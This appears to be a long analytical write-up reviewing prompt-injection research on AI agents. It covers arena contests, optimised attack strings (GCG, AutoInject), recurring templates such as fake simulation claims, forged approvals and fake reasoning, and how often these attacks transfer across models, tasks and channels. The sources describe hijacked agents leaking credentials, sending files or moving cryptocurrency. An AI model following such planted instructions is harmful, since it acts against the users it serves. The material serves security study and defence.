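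A different Gray Swan benchmark gives similar results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an equal and independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100, so some targets resisted for far longer than equal chances would predict.

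A better attacker may still break a scenario that nobody broke. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an internal model that attacks other models and learns from the results, and tested it on a replica of the arena. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it had not trained on, while human red-teamers succeeded in only a small share of them. GPT-Red could write a new text for each scenario, so this result shows what a targeted attacker can do. A single planted text might succeed much less often.

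### Running the successful attacks again

After the contest, the organisers removed duplicates from the successful attacks and kept at most nine for each pair of model and scenario. They ran the remaining 2,679 attacks on all 13 models, plus Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that answers without reasoning first. In each rerun, only the model changed, while the scenario, the user's request and the planted text stayed the same.

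| Target model | Share of the rerun attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | 35% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

These rates are far above those in the contest because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model. The rates also depend on which models the attacks came from. Weak models supplied most of the set: 344 attacks came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from Opus 4.5. The organisers also reran each attack on the model it came from. About 67 attacks worked on Opus. If half of its own 44 attacks worked again, they would make up a third of those 67, and attacks from other models would have worked on Opus less than 2% of the time.

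How well an attack transferred to other models depended heavily on which model it had first beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, and those that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked 12% to 69% of the time. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus, where they worked 1% to 5% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models, but only 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus. The organisers published 95 attacks on Qwen that worked on none of the closed models, because releasing them would not put those models at risk.

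Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation would produce much the same pattern. Suppose each text has a strength, each model has a resistance, and a text works whenever its strength exceeds the model's resistance. A text that works on the most resistant model then works on all the others, while one that works on a weak model may work on no others. The strongest text is the best choice against every model, so an attacker who must use one text for all of them does as well as one who can switch. Across models, the best-string rate $B$ would equal the per-task search rate $C$.

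The contest only partly fits this rule. If the rule held exactly, the Opus attacks would have worked every time on every other model, instead of 44% to 81% of the time. Still, the results suggest that not knowing which model each reader uses only modestly reduces a broadcaster's success, provided the text is strong enough to beat the most robust model. Dziemian writes that an attacker who cracks the most robust model will "likely crack everything", but 44 attacks from at most 13 scenarios are limited evidence for so broad a claim. Participants may also have developed some of these texts on weaker models before trying them on Opus, which would raise the transfer rates, though a real attacker could do the same.

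The drop in attack success from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest evidence of how existing attacks fare when a developer releases a new model. The same texts worked 45% of the time against the older model and 16% against the newer one. The comparison is biased against the older model because 344 of the attacks had been selected for beating it. But even if all 344 worked on it again, the other 2,335 would still have succeeded about 37% of the time, so most of the drop is real. Still, over 400 of the old attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro unedited.

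More recent models do better still, although on other tests. According to Help Net Security, a method that had fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, on a newer injection benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan's own tracker puts the rate within 15 attacks at 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download. Because these rates allow the attacker 15 tries, they are not comparable with the 45% and 16% above. They do show that a planted text's chance of success depends heavily on which model its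 reader runs.

### What a 50% rerun rate implies

The organisers also reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten. Against the Claude and GPT families, the attacks worked again at least 50% of the time, about the same as against much weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues mention this partly as a limitation, because the result of a single run can be misleading.

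The result matters for the broadcast argument because it shows that the attempts differed greatly in strength. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same 0.5% chance of success, rerunning the 44 successful attacks would produce 0.2 successes on average. At a 50% success rate on rerun, they produce 22, which chance cannot explain.

The rerun formula from the previous section, $E[p^2]/E[p]$, turns this into a rough picture of how strong they were. Suppose a share $q$ of attempts used a text that works half the time, and all the others used texts that never work. The average is then $0.5q$, which equals 0.5% if $q$ is 1%. The rerun rate is

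$$\frac{0.01\times 0.5^2}{0.01\times 0.5}=0.5,$$

as observed. Of the 12,000 attempts on Opus, about 120 would have used a text with an even chance of success, and about 60 of those would have succeeded. An attacker who kept one of these texts would have a success rate 100 times the published average, in that scenario.

Other distributions fit the same two numbers. Half of the successful texts might work every time, while the other half succeeded once by luck. Or the successful texts' success rates might be spread evenly from 0% to 100%, in which case one in ten would work more than 90% of the time. Distinguishing these possibilities would take several reruns of each text, and the organisers' main analysis relied on one. The 44 Opus attacks are also a small sample, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either side of 50%. If the prompt judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of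 response, it may do so again on the rerun, which would inflate the rate.

The most important assumption is that the scenario stays fixed. The rerun used the same user request, tools and position for the planted text, so a text that works half the time there could be useless elsewhere. The 0.5% average covers all 37 scenarios, including 24 in which nobody succeeded against Opus. If participants spread their attempts evenly, the average in the 13 scenarios where someone succeeded was about 1.4%. Fitting the same model to those 13 alone gives about one attempt in 35 with a text that works half the time, so strong texts seemed rare partly because the overall average included scenarios where every text failed.

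A text's success rate across the whole contest depends heavily on how many scenarios it works in. If it works half the time in one scenario and never in the other 36, the rate is about 1.4%. If it works half the time in all 13 scenarios that someone broke, the rate is about 18%. On a page read by 10,000 agents with tasks like the contest's, those rates predict about 135 and 1,760 victims, while the contest average of 0.5% predicts 50. The reruns don't show where the best text falls in this range, because nobody tried a text unchanged in a second scenario.

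### Templates that work across scenarios

The contest provides some evidence on whether attacks transfer between scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues represented the meaning of each successful attack as a list of numbers, linked attacks whose lists were very similar, and found five clusters of linked attacks that each covered at least three scenarios.

| What the texts in the cluster have in common | Scenarios | Models | Successful texts |
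|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the agent is in a simulation with a control panel | 21 | 9 | 63 |
| Formal document that claims to replace the agent's rules | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| Visually formatted rules that claim top priority | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Invented behaviour modes that decide how rules apply | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Harmless content that leads into a command | 3 | 9 | 19 |

One participant wrote all 63 texts in the largest cluster, which covers about half of the contest's scenarios. Each of the next three clusters also had a single author. So one person, without knowing which models were behind the names, could find a template that worked for an email assistant, a coding agent and other kinds of task. The number of successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply around the times participants discovered such templates.

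The clusters of near-identical texts are the contest's best evidence for the broadcast argument, but they don't show that one string works on many readers. The attacker changed a sentence or a few words for each scenario, and someone who plants a page cannot make those edits for each reader.

Some of the edits may have been necessary only because each contest scenario required its own harmful action. A text written to open a garage door, for example, could not also change a product review. A broadcaster can choose one action that many agents can take, such as running a command, and use it in every copy. Other edits probably fitted the text to the user's request or the place where it appeared, and a broadcaster would lose the benefit of those. The published results do not separate the two kinds of edit.

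The clusters that Dziemian and colleagues built also leave out failed attacks, so a template that covers 21 scenarios may have failed many times in each of them. The 63 texts can account for at most 63, or a third, of the 189 possible combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models. The template may have failed in the remaining combinations, or nobody may have tried it there. Without the number of attempts, its success rate cannot be calculated.

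The organisers used language models to sort all attempts into 27 strategies, such as imitating the model's own reasoning or impersonating an authority. Success rates by strategy ranged only from 1.6% to 4.3%, so knowing a text's strategy helps little in predicting whether it will work. The most successful strategies against tool-using, coding and computer-use agents were mostly different, with one in common. Imitating the model's reasoning, by contrast, was effective against Claude, GPT and open-weight models. This suggests that a broadcast text may lose more effectiveness when the task changes than when the model changes. The comparison is weak, though, because one participant could contribute many attempts with the same strategy.

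A strategy that looks mediocre on average over thousands of amateur and professional attempts can evidently still have a much stronger version. Fake reasoning succeeded in 4.3% of the contest attempts that used it, while a fake-reasoning method found by an early version of GPT-Red fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. The settings differed, so the ratio between the two rates means little.

Near-copies also make a count of successful attacks misleading, because each one counts as a separate success. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes this problem in automated attacks. Researchers ran two attack tools on a small model over 560 tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 successful attacks, and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and attacked it in new ways. The version trained on the larger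 collection was easier to hijack, with a worst result of 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the other version.

The researchers attribute this at least partly to tools that find one working trick and reword it for task after task. The final test used only 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them, and the larger collection did worse in three of four setups. If the explanation is right, thousands of successful attacks may represent only a few ideas, and developers who train a model against all of them may leave other weaknesses open. A trick that works on hundreds of tasks with rewording is also a natural starting point for an attacker whose text has to work without rewording.

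### An upper bound and a warning about scale

Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as "an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability" because participants could see the whole conversation and knew the target action. They add that even low rates mean real risk when agents process thousands of outside inputs a day. The two statements are compatible if each input carries a separate attack by someone with less information than the participants had. An attack that succeeds less than 0.5% of the time can still succeed regularly if people attempt it often enough.

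The upper-bound claim is well supported for an ordinary attempt by an ordinary attacker. Besides showing the conversation, the organisers asked for any filters in front of the models to be switched off and disabled reasoning by default. In the reruns, reasoning made Kimi K2 somewhat harder to hijack. Real attackers usually face filters, and often models that reason before acting.

The 0.5% average is not an upper limit for a text that someone has tested and chosen. It includes every failed draft, and a person who plants a page can discard those drafts before publishing. Participants' knowledge of the conversation does not simply inflate the average either, since they used it on one scenario at a time and never had to write a text for readers with different tasks. The concealment requirement also lowers the success rates, by a factor of about four for Opus. When a chosen text was rerun in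 a fixed scenario, the success rate was 50%.

The warning about scale, by contrast, would greatly overstate the number of successes if 0.5% were multiplied by all of the thousands of inputs that an agent reads in a day, because most of them carry no attack. The relevant count is the number of agents that read a planted text. Dziemian and colleagues advise against treating their absolute rates as measures of security in real deployments, because participants spread their effort unevenly over models and strategies.

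Gray Swan has kept running the arena, with further rounds through August 2026, according to Reflection AI. CAISI argues that security tests have to keep changing because attackers keep finding new methods and adapting them to particular targets. New rounds will keep the averages current, but they will not measure how well the same text works on readers with different tasks, because the contest gives each participant one scenario at a time.

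## Experiments that test one string on many tasks

To measure how well one planted text works across different tasks, researchers have to fix the text before changing the task. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, did this with web-browsing agents. For each of five real sites, they searched for a string using 25 goals a user might give an agent there, such as finding a page or following a link. They then left the string unchanged in the page's code and gave the agent 200 other goals. On every site, the agent took the attacker's chosen action for at least 83% of the new goals.

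### Strings computed from a model's weights

The agent in these tests ran on Browser Gym, an open-source framework, with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights Meta publishes. Browser Gym converts a page into a text outline, places it in the prompt with the user's goal and a list of allowed actions, and carries out the action the model chooses. Johnson and colleagues picked a different target action for each site. On a tour company's site the target was clicking an advertisement, and on Google Translate it was closing the tab.

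They found the strings with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that needs the model's internals. At each step, GCG uses the weights to estimate how replacing each token of the string would change the probability of the attacker's target output. It tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. The result is mostly meaningless text. To make one string $s$ work for many goals, the search minimises

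$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta\left(y \mid x_i^{\text{pre}},\, s,\, x_i^{\text{post}}\right),$$

where $y$ is the target output, $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives it, and $x_i^{\text{pre}}$ and $x_i^{\text{post}}$ are the parts of prompt $i$ before and after the string. This is close to looking for the row with the highest mean in a table of strings and contexts. The logarithm adds a large penalty for any goal on which the string almost never works, so the search favours strings that work fairly well on all 25 goals over strings that work perfectly on most and never on the rest.

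The 83% is strong evidence that a single string can work across hundreds of tasks, and the 200 test goals played no part in the search. But only the user's goal varied, while the model, agent program, list of actions and page stayed the same. Some target actions named a page element by its number, which could change if the site's owner edited the page. The strings tended to fail on goals with one obvious action, such as clicking the logo to return to the homepage. They also failed when the model wrote out reasoning before choosing an action, which many newer agents do by default.

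Johnson and colleagues varied the page instead. They considered a malicious browser extension that adds the string to every login page a user visits. They optimised one string on eight login pages and tested it on eleven others. The agent leaked the username or password on six of the eleven, including three where it leaked both. Eleven pages are too few for a precise rate, and getting an agent to send credentials to an outsider is harder than getting it to make a single click. Still, the result suggests that a string's success rate falls more when the page changes than when the user's goal changes.

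The strings did not work on two other open models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Johnson and colleagues suggest that optimising on several models at once could fix this, but they did not try it. An attacker cannot run GCG directly on the main GPT, Claude or Gemini models, because their developers keep the weights private. The attacker could optimise a string on an open model and hope that it transfers, but *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that strings optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. The 83% therefore shows what is possible on a weak model whose weights the attacker has, but it is not an estimate for the closed models that most people's agents used in 2026.

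### Strings found by querying the model

An attacker without the weights can still send texts to a model and revise them based on its responses. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with one such method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one language model writes injections, another scores the target's responses, and the first model improves the most promising injections. They ran both in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant with email, banking, travel and team-chat tools and uses code to check whether the attacker's action took place. Across 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, TAP succeeded on 45.2% with the open model Qwen3 4B, compared with 24.1% for GCG. On GPT-5, TAP succeeded about 5% of the time.

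Hofer and colleagues also optimised injections over a set of tasks at once. These injections carried over to tasks and domains outside that set, and they did as well as injections optimised for a single task, or better. Since $B\le C$, the searches for a single task must have stopped short of the best string. Hofer and colleagues partly attribute the carry-over to the agent's context, which already contains details such as the tool names, so an injection only has to steer the model towards using them.

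At least in the GCG version, the search produced a fixed beginning and ending for the injected text, but the attacker's goal between them changed from test to test. The result is therefore closer to a template than to a single string, although a broadcaster could use one goal throughout.

In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) come closest to testing one fixed string on closed models. Their system, AutoInject, trains a small language model to write a short suffix that follows a standard injected instruction. It only needs to query the target agent, up to 260 times per suffix. To test transfer, they trained suffixes on GPT-5-nano with five banking examples and then tried them on other tasks and models.

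One test also kept the attacker's goal the same and changed only the user's request, across 16 banking tasks. The attack worked 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 7.9% on GPT-4.1-nano, 2.5% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each figure is an average over repeated training runs, so the best individual suffix did at least as well. It is less certain that the whole text could serve as a broadcast, because the template in the paper's appendix is tailored to one reader: it addresses the model by name and carries the user's signature. The main text describes a plainer template.

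In another test, they added the same suffix to eight pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from all four AgentDojo domains. Success ranged from 10.0% on GPT-5-nano to 55.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The jump from 1.7% to 55.8% on that Gemini model shows how much the rate depends on the tasks and goals chosen. Eight pairs are also a small sample of what readers of a public page might be doing.

The fixed suffixes also outperformed RL-Hammer, which writes a new prompt for each pair, on four of the five models. RL-Hammer did better on GPT-5-nano, with a 25.0% success rate. All of its successes there came from the two banking pairs, the domain it had trained on, so tailoring prompts to the task helped it only where the new tasks resembled its training tasks.

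### How far one template gets

Chen and colleagues also ran six handwritten injection templates on all 949 AgentDojo pairs and compared them with AutoInject, which searched separately for each pair. The results give rough real-world counterparts of the attempt-averaged rate, the best-string rate and the per-task search rate, with templates in place of strings.

| Model | Average of six templates | Best of the six | New search for each pair |
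|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.5% | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 22.9% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 11.1% | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.8% | 1.6% | 11.5% |

The best template worked two to three times as often as the average one. A new search for each pair raised success by another factor of two to seven. The average therefore underestimated the risk of a planted page on every model, while the search rate overestimated it by at least as much. These results come from only six templates, which is a tiny sample.

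AutoInject's own suffixes are harder to compare. One suffix kept reappearing in training, and Chen and colleagues credit it with successful attacks on 70 of the 949 pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, or 7.4%. That count may include only the pairs for which the search arrived at that suffix. If so, the suffix would probably work on more. On GPT-5-nano, none of the five most common suffixes worked on more than six pairs.

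The models in these tests are mostly small and inexpensive, and none is a current flagship. Chen and colleagues had trouble testing Claude Haiku 4.5 because it kept asking for clarification before acting, and AgentDojo is designed for agents that act immediately. They suggest that training models to seek confirmation could be an effective defence. Seeking confirmation would protect an agent that reads a page containing an injection only if someone is there to answer and notices that the request is strange.

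### The same text and task on different models

A broadcaster doesn't know which model each reader uses. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much attack success varies between models. They built 18 ordinary tasks on copies of six websites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, and wrote 35 injection templates. Each template combined one of seven persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to authority, with one of five ways of manipulating a model, such as planting fake reasoning steps. They ran all 630 combinations of task and template on six models and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the planted button or link. Attacks succeeded 25% of the time on average, ranging from 13% on GPT-5 to 43% on DeepSeek-R1.

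Injections that succeeded on GPT-5 also succeeded on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues define transfer as the share of tasks hijacked on one model that are also hijacked on another, and their figures match counts of individual combinations of task and template. A template that worked on GPT-5 in one calendar task is counted for that task, regardless of its results on the other 17. The 82.5% therefore measures transfer between models on the same task, not transfer between tasks.

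The two transfer rates differ partly because far more combinations succeeded on DeepSeek-R1 (273) than on GPT-5 (80). Of these, 71 succeeded on both models, which is 89% of the successes on GPT-5 but only 26% of those on DeepSeek-R1. Even if all 80 had succeeded on both, the transfer rate from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 would have been only 29%. The overlap is still far larger than chance would produce, since about 35 combinations would have succeeded on both models if they failed independently. This agrees with the Arena's reruns, in which Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had beaten the most resistant models transferred best.

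The same data allow a rough estimate of how well a single template worked across tasks. Each of the 35 templates ran 108 times, once for each task on each model. According to Korgul and colleagues, the most effective combinations of persuasion and manipulation each produced about 4–5% of the 948 successes, or 38 to 47. The best templates therefore succeeded about 35–44% of the time, against an average of 25%. The gap is small, and several templates were about equally good, so the results look more like the even world than the concentrated one. But the researchers built all 35 templates from techniques already known to work, so the average did not include the many failed drafts that an open contest collects.

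The position and appearance of the injection mattered more than its wording. In a controlled comparison on one email task, buttons succeeded in 46–66% of runs on three models, while links with paired texts succeeded in 6–9%. On the LinkedIn copy, injections in a person's "About" section succeeded much more often than those in a random post. A page's owner can place a button anywhere on it, which someone who can only leave a comment usually cannot do.

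Tailoring the text to the task also helped. Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of the wording for two tasks, for example by mentioning the event details the user had asked about. Average success rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on the calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task. Korgul and colleagues warn against generalising from these two tasks. A broadcaster might still keep some of this benefit, because the page limits what readers are likely to ask. For example, an agent that opens a calendar event is probably looking for its details.

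Korgul and colleagues also tested whether adding a screenshot of the page changed the success rate. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the calendar site, attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time when the model received only a text outline of the page and 10.5% when it also received a screenshot. With about 105 runs in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. The agent program and its tools were the same in every test.

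### High success rates on one site

Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, report success rates of 80–100% and conclude that their attack exploits weaknesses shared by current language models. They built a travel website called City-Explorer, planted instructions in its comments and images, and asked agents to summarise or analyse the page. The instructions presented the malicious step as help with the user's task, for example by claiming that the page was out of date and linking to a newer version. In demonstrations on four agents, including OpenAI's Operator, the attacks made agents join a video call with the camera on or send a local file to the attacker.

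The success rates come from 20 trials for each combination of attack and model, using the agent program Browser Use with models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Simple attacks, such as redirecting the agent to another site, tended to work immediately with identical wording on different models. Shapira and colleagues sometimes had to reword more complex ones, such as stealing a file or posting on social media, for a particular model. The 80–100% range covers both kinds, so it partly reflects texts adjusted to the target model.

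They also did not test transfer between sites. Every demonstration started from City-Explorer, and other sites appeared only as places where the hijacked agent then acted. Twenty trials of one attack on one model and one page measure roughly how often that attack succeeds when repeated under the same conditions. They show that a carefully written text can be reliable in its own setting, although 16 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%.

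The demonstrations show that the user's request and the agent's permissions can each stop a text from working. Operator posted a comment on the user's behalf after the user had asked it to handle the task from start to finish while away. Without that request, Shapira and colleagues found it much harder to make Operator post without asking for confirmation. Turning on the camera requires an agent that runs inside the user's own browser, where the user has already granted camera access, and stealing a file requires access to the user's disk. Redirecting the agent or making it abandon its task works on every type of agent they studied. A broadcaster therefore has to choose between a harmful action that few of the readers' agents can perform and a milder one that nearly all of them can.

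### Shared patterns and missing tests

The 2026 AgentBeats Security Arena tested whether attacks transfer between very different jobs, such as approving expenses and reordering industrial supplies. Lambda, a cloud computing company, ran it with the University of California, Berkeley, and described the results in *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*. Twenty-two teams each built an attacking agent and a defending agent, all on the open model gpt-oss-20b. The final round used 21 scenarios the teams had not seen. Attackers could revise their text after every attempt, while defenders kept no memory of earlier attempts.

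Of the 1,433 winning attacks, 664 fell into four rhetorical patterns that together covered 14 scenarios. In one of these patterns, the attacker invents an earlier approval, with a memo and a reference code, and asks the agent to process the request automatically. The other six patterns were each concentrated in one scenario. Two teams moved at least 13 places between the public and the final rankings. The team that fell had built its attacker to recognise each scenario and use a specialised method for it, while the team that rose had used general methods for every scenario. This supports the idea that a general approach can work across tasks, but the attackers still wrote new text for each one, as attackers did with the template that covered 21 scenarios in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

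About 9% of the winning attacks had a nearly identical counterpart that failed, sometimes with only one word changed. Lambda concludes that small changes in wording can decide the outcome. Chance could also explain some of these pairs, and rerunning both texts would test this. If wording matters this much, a broadcaster would have good reason to test the exact text before planting it, and a small change in how a page reaches the model could make the attack fail.

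Lambda also ran the competition on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the same patterns dominated. In its post, Lambda gives no success rate for any individual text on these models but promises the full analysis and the dataset later. In *Securing Agents in the Wild*, an invited talk at a 2026 conference, Jain presents the competition as an alternative to handwritten jailbreak prompts, which she calls brittle across models.

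No study published by October 2026 appears to test one complete, unchanged text across different user tasks, agent programs and current closed models together. Each experiment below measures part of the conditions a broadcaster would face.

| Study | Text held fixed | What varied | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, navigation goals | Whole string, for each site | User's goal | Model, agent program, tools, page | At least 83% on each site |
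| Johnson and colleagues, login pages | Whole string | Page | Model, agent program, tools, user's instruction | Both credentials on 3 of 11 pages |
| Hofer and colleagues, GCG on many tasks | Beginning and ending | User's task, attacker's goal, domain and its tools; model in transfer tests | Benchmark program | Carried over to new tasks, but not from small open models to GPT-5 |
| Chen and colleagues, 16 banking tasks | Suffix and attacker's goal | User's task, model | Benchmark program, banking tools | 1.7–45.0%, depending on the model |
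| Chen and colleagues, eight mixed pairs | Suffix only | User's task, attacker's goal, domain and its tools, model | Benchmark program | 10.0–55.8%, depending on the model |
| Korgul and colleagues, transfer rates | Template, within one task | Model | Task, page, agent program, tools | 82.5% from GPT-5, 39.1% from DeepSeek-R1 |
| Shapira and colleagues, repeated trials | Some texts; others reworded by model | Model, attacker's goal | Starting site, agent program | 80–100% |
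| Lambda, final round | None | Scenario, attacker's text | Model | Four patterns across 14 of 21 scenarios |

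## Fixed test suites and attackers who revise each injection

Most published injection rates come from fixed test suites. Researchers choose the attacks and tasks in advance and run every model on the same combinations, which makes models easy to compare. The published rate averages over all the combinations, including many that agents reading a particular page would never encounter. For example, agents that read a project's installation guide are mostly installing something, so the rate for installation tasks matters more for that page than the average.

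### Differences between tasks

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents, which issued one command at a time inside an isolated container. They wrote 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or writing documentation, and 56 attacks with goals ranging from stealing access keys to installing a malicious package. They placed each attack in material the agent was likely to read, such as a file or a command's output, and ran it once on every task that had a suitable place for it, for a total of 26,220 runs without defences.

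Attacks compromised the agent in 19.6% of runs, averaged across the models. A language model judged each run from its record and counted the agent as compromised if the planted text changed the agent's actions or decisions. Automatic checks for concrete evidence, such as a stolen file, gave a rate of 15.4%. People also judged a sample of runs, and the language model missed 24 of the 60 compromises they found. The sample contained unusually many disputed runs, so it doesn't show how far the 19.6% is off. A spending limit cut short the runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its 3.2% rate, the lowest for any model, is not evidence of robustness.

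The average covers very different tasks. On half of the 40 tasks, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time. On four tasks they succeeded about half the time:

| Task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Writing technical documentation | 51.6% |
| Organising files | 49.9% |
| Removing insecure cryptography from a project | 49.1% |
| Setting up a project's dependencies | 47.9% |
| Processing images (the lowest of the 40) | 4.6% |

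If 10,000 agents read a page with an average attack from this suite, the overall rate predicts about 1,960 victims. The figure is about 4,960 if the readers' tasks resemble the four most vulnerable tasks, and about 890 if they resemble the safer half of the suite. An attacker can choose where to plant a text and will prefer pages whose readers do vulnerable tasks. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the most vulnerable tasks told the agent to read material in its environment and made it explore before acting. They picked these tasks for study because their attack success rates were high, and did not check whether safer tasks share these features.

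Each task's rate is itself an average over dozens of attacks, and the best attack must work at least as often as the average. Nguyen and colleagues labelled every run they released with its model, task and attack, so anyone can calculate how often each of the 56 attacks worked across all the tasks it ran on. That would come close to the best-string rate $B$ if each attack used the same text on every task. But at least some attacks seem to be templates with a task-specific opening, which a broadcaster could not supply for every reader. In one published run, the agent was fixing cryptographic code, and the planted text claimed that work on such code had to wait for an access review. In another, the agent was measuring disk usage, and the text claimed that the disk scan was blocked.

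Readers of the same page may also use different agent programs. Nguyen and colleagues reran 456 successful combinations of model, task and attack in two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22.4% succeeded. They did not rerun them in the original program, so the drop includes attacks that would have failed on a second run anyway. If half would have worked again, as in the Arena's reruns, changing the program stopped a little more than half of those.

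The developer's instructions to the agent also affect whether an attack succeeds. On the most vulnerable tasks, 20 of the attacks succeeded in 58.2% of runs across five models. When the researchers told the agents to ignore instructions found in files and command output, and repeated this after every step, the rate fell to 14.3%. The two figures cover slightly different sets of runs, but the difference is large enough to show that an attack's success depends on much more than the model.

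### Differences between channels

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) varied the channel that carries the attack. They installed OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer, on a rented server and connected it to working test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. They tried 169 attacks on each of five models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent achieved the attacker's goal, for example by disabling the firewall or transferring cryptocurrency.

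| Channel | Attacks per model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group chats (WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack) | 15 | 100% on all five models |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% on Claude Opus 4.6, 100% on the others |
| Documents on the computer | 50 | 0–50% |
| Email | 50 | 2–20% |
| Gist (a public GitHub page for sharing text or code) | 50 | 20% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0% on the others |

Overall success rates ranged from 10.7% for Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates depend heavily on how many attacks each channel had. The test suite combined ten templates with five goals for email, documents and Gist, but used only one chat template and four repository attacks. Weighting the five channels equally would raise the overall rates to between 30% and 52%. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded on Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chats.

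Group chat was the worst channel because OpenClaw passes messages from group members to the model with the same label as the user's own requests, while it labels tool output differently. The attack worked even from accounts the user had never connected to the agent. A change to the program might therefore fix most of the problem without a better model.

The high success rate in group chats matters less for a broadcaster, because a message reaches only the agents in that group. Repository links and Gist pages are public, and the repository attacks had among the highest success rates in the table while the Gist attacks had among the lowest. The repository attacks hid the harmful behaviour in code that the agent installed or ran, so the model did not have to obey a planted instruction. There were only four of these attacks, so their success rate is very uncertain. The Gist attacks relied on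 planted instructions and failed every time on four models.

An average over templates can hide how much they differ. In the Gist result for Gemini, ten of 50 attacks succeeded, which could mean that two of the ten templates worked for all five goals or that every template worked for one goal. A broadcaster who found one of the two successful templates would have a 100% success rate in the first case, compared with 20% for any template in the second. Zhao and colleagues ran each attack once and acknowledge that repeated runs would make the uncertainty clearer.

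### Revising the injection after each failure

A fixed suite tests each injection as written, but a real attacker can read the agent's response to a failed injection and rewrite the text. Researchers at the AI search company Perplexity and at Purdue and Rutgers universities tested both approaches in *BrowseSafe++*. Each of their 1,024 tasks had a web page, a user's request and an injection, and most of the injections were collected from real websites. They ran each original injection once on each of seven agents. If it failed, an automated attacker revised it and tried again, up to 64 tries in total.

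Each try begins in a copy of the same test environment, with email, files and invented private data. After the agent finishes, a verifier checks whether its answer or its changes to the environment meet the attacker's goal. The system stops at the first success. After a failure, one language model examines what went wrong, and another rewrites the injection. The second model can change the injection's wording, formatting and position, but not the user's request or the rest of the page. The system also keeps earlier attempts, grouped by strategy, so it can return to a promising idea or start again from the original.

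| Agent's model | Original injection | Revised, goals that change application state | Revised, goals met in the answer | Revised, all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 7.90% | 40.57% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 28.52% | 81.43% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 59.45% | 86.00% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 83.51% | 96.86% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 82.13% | 98.00% | 93.55% |
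| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 90.03% | 96.86% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 91.41% | 97.00% | 95.41% |

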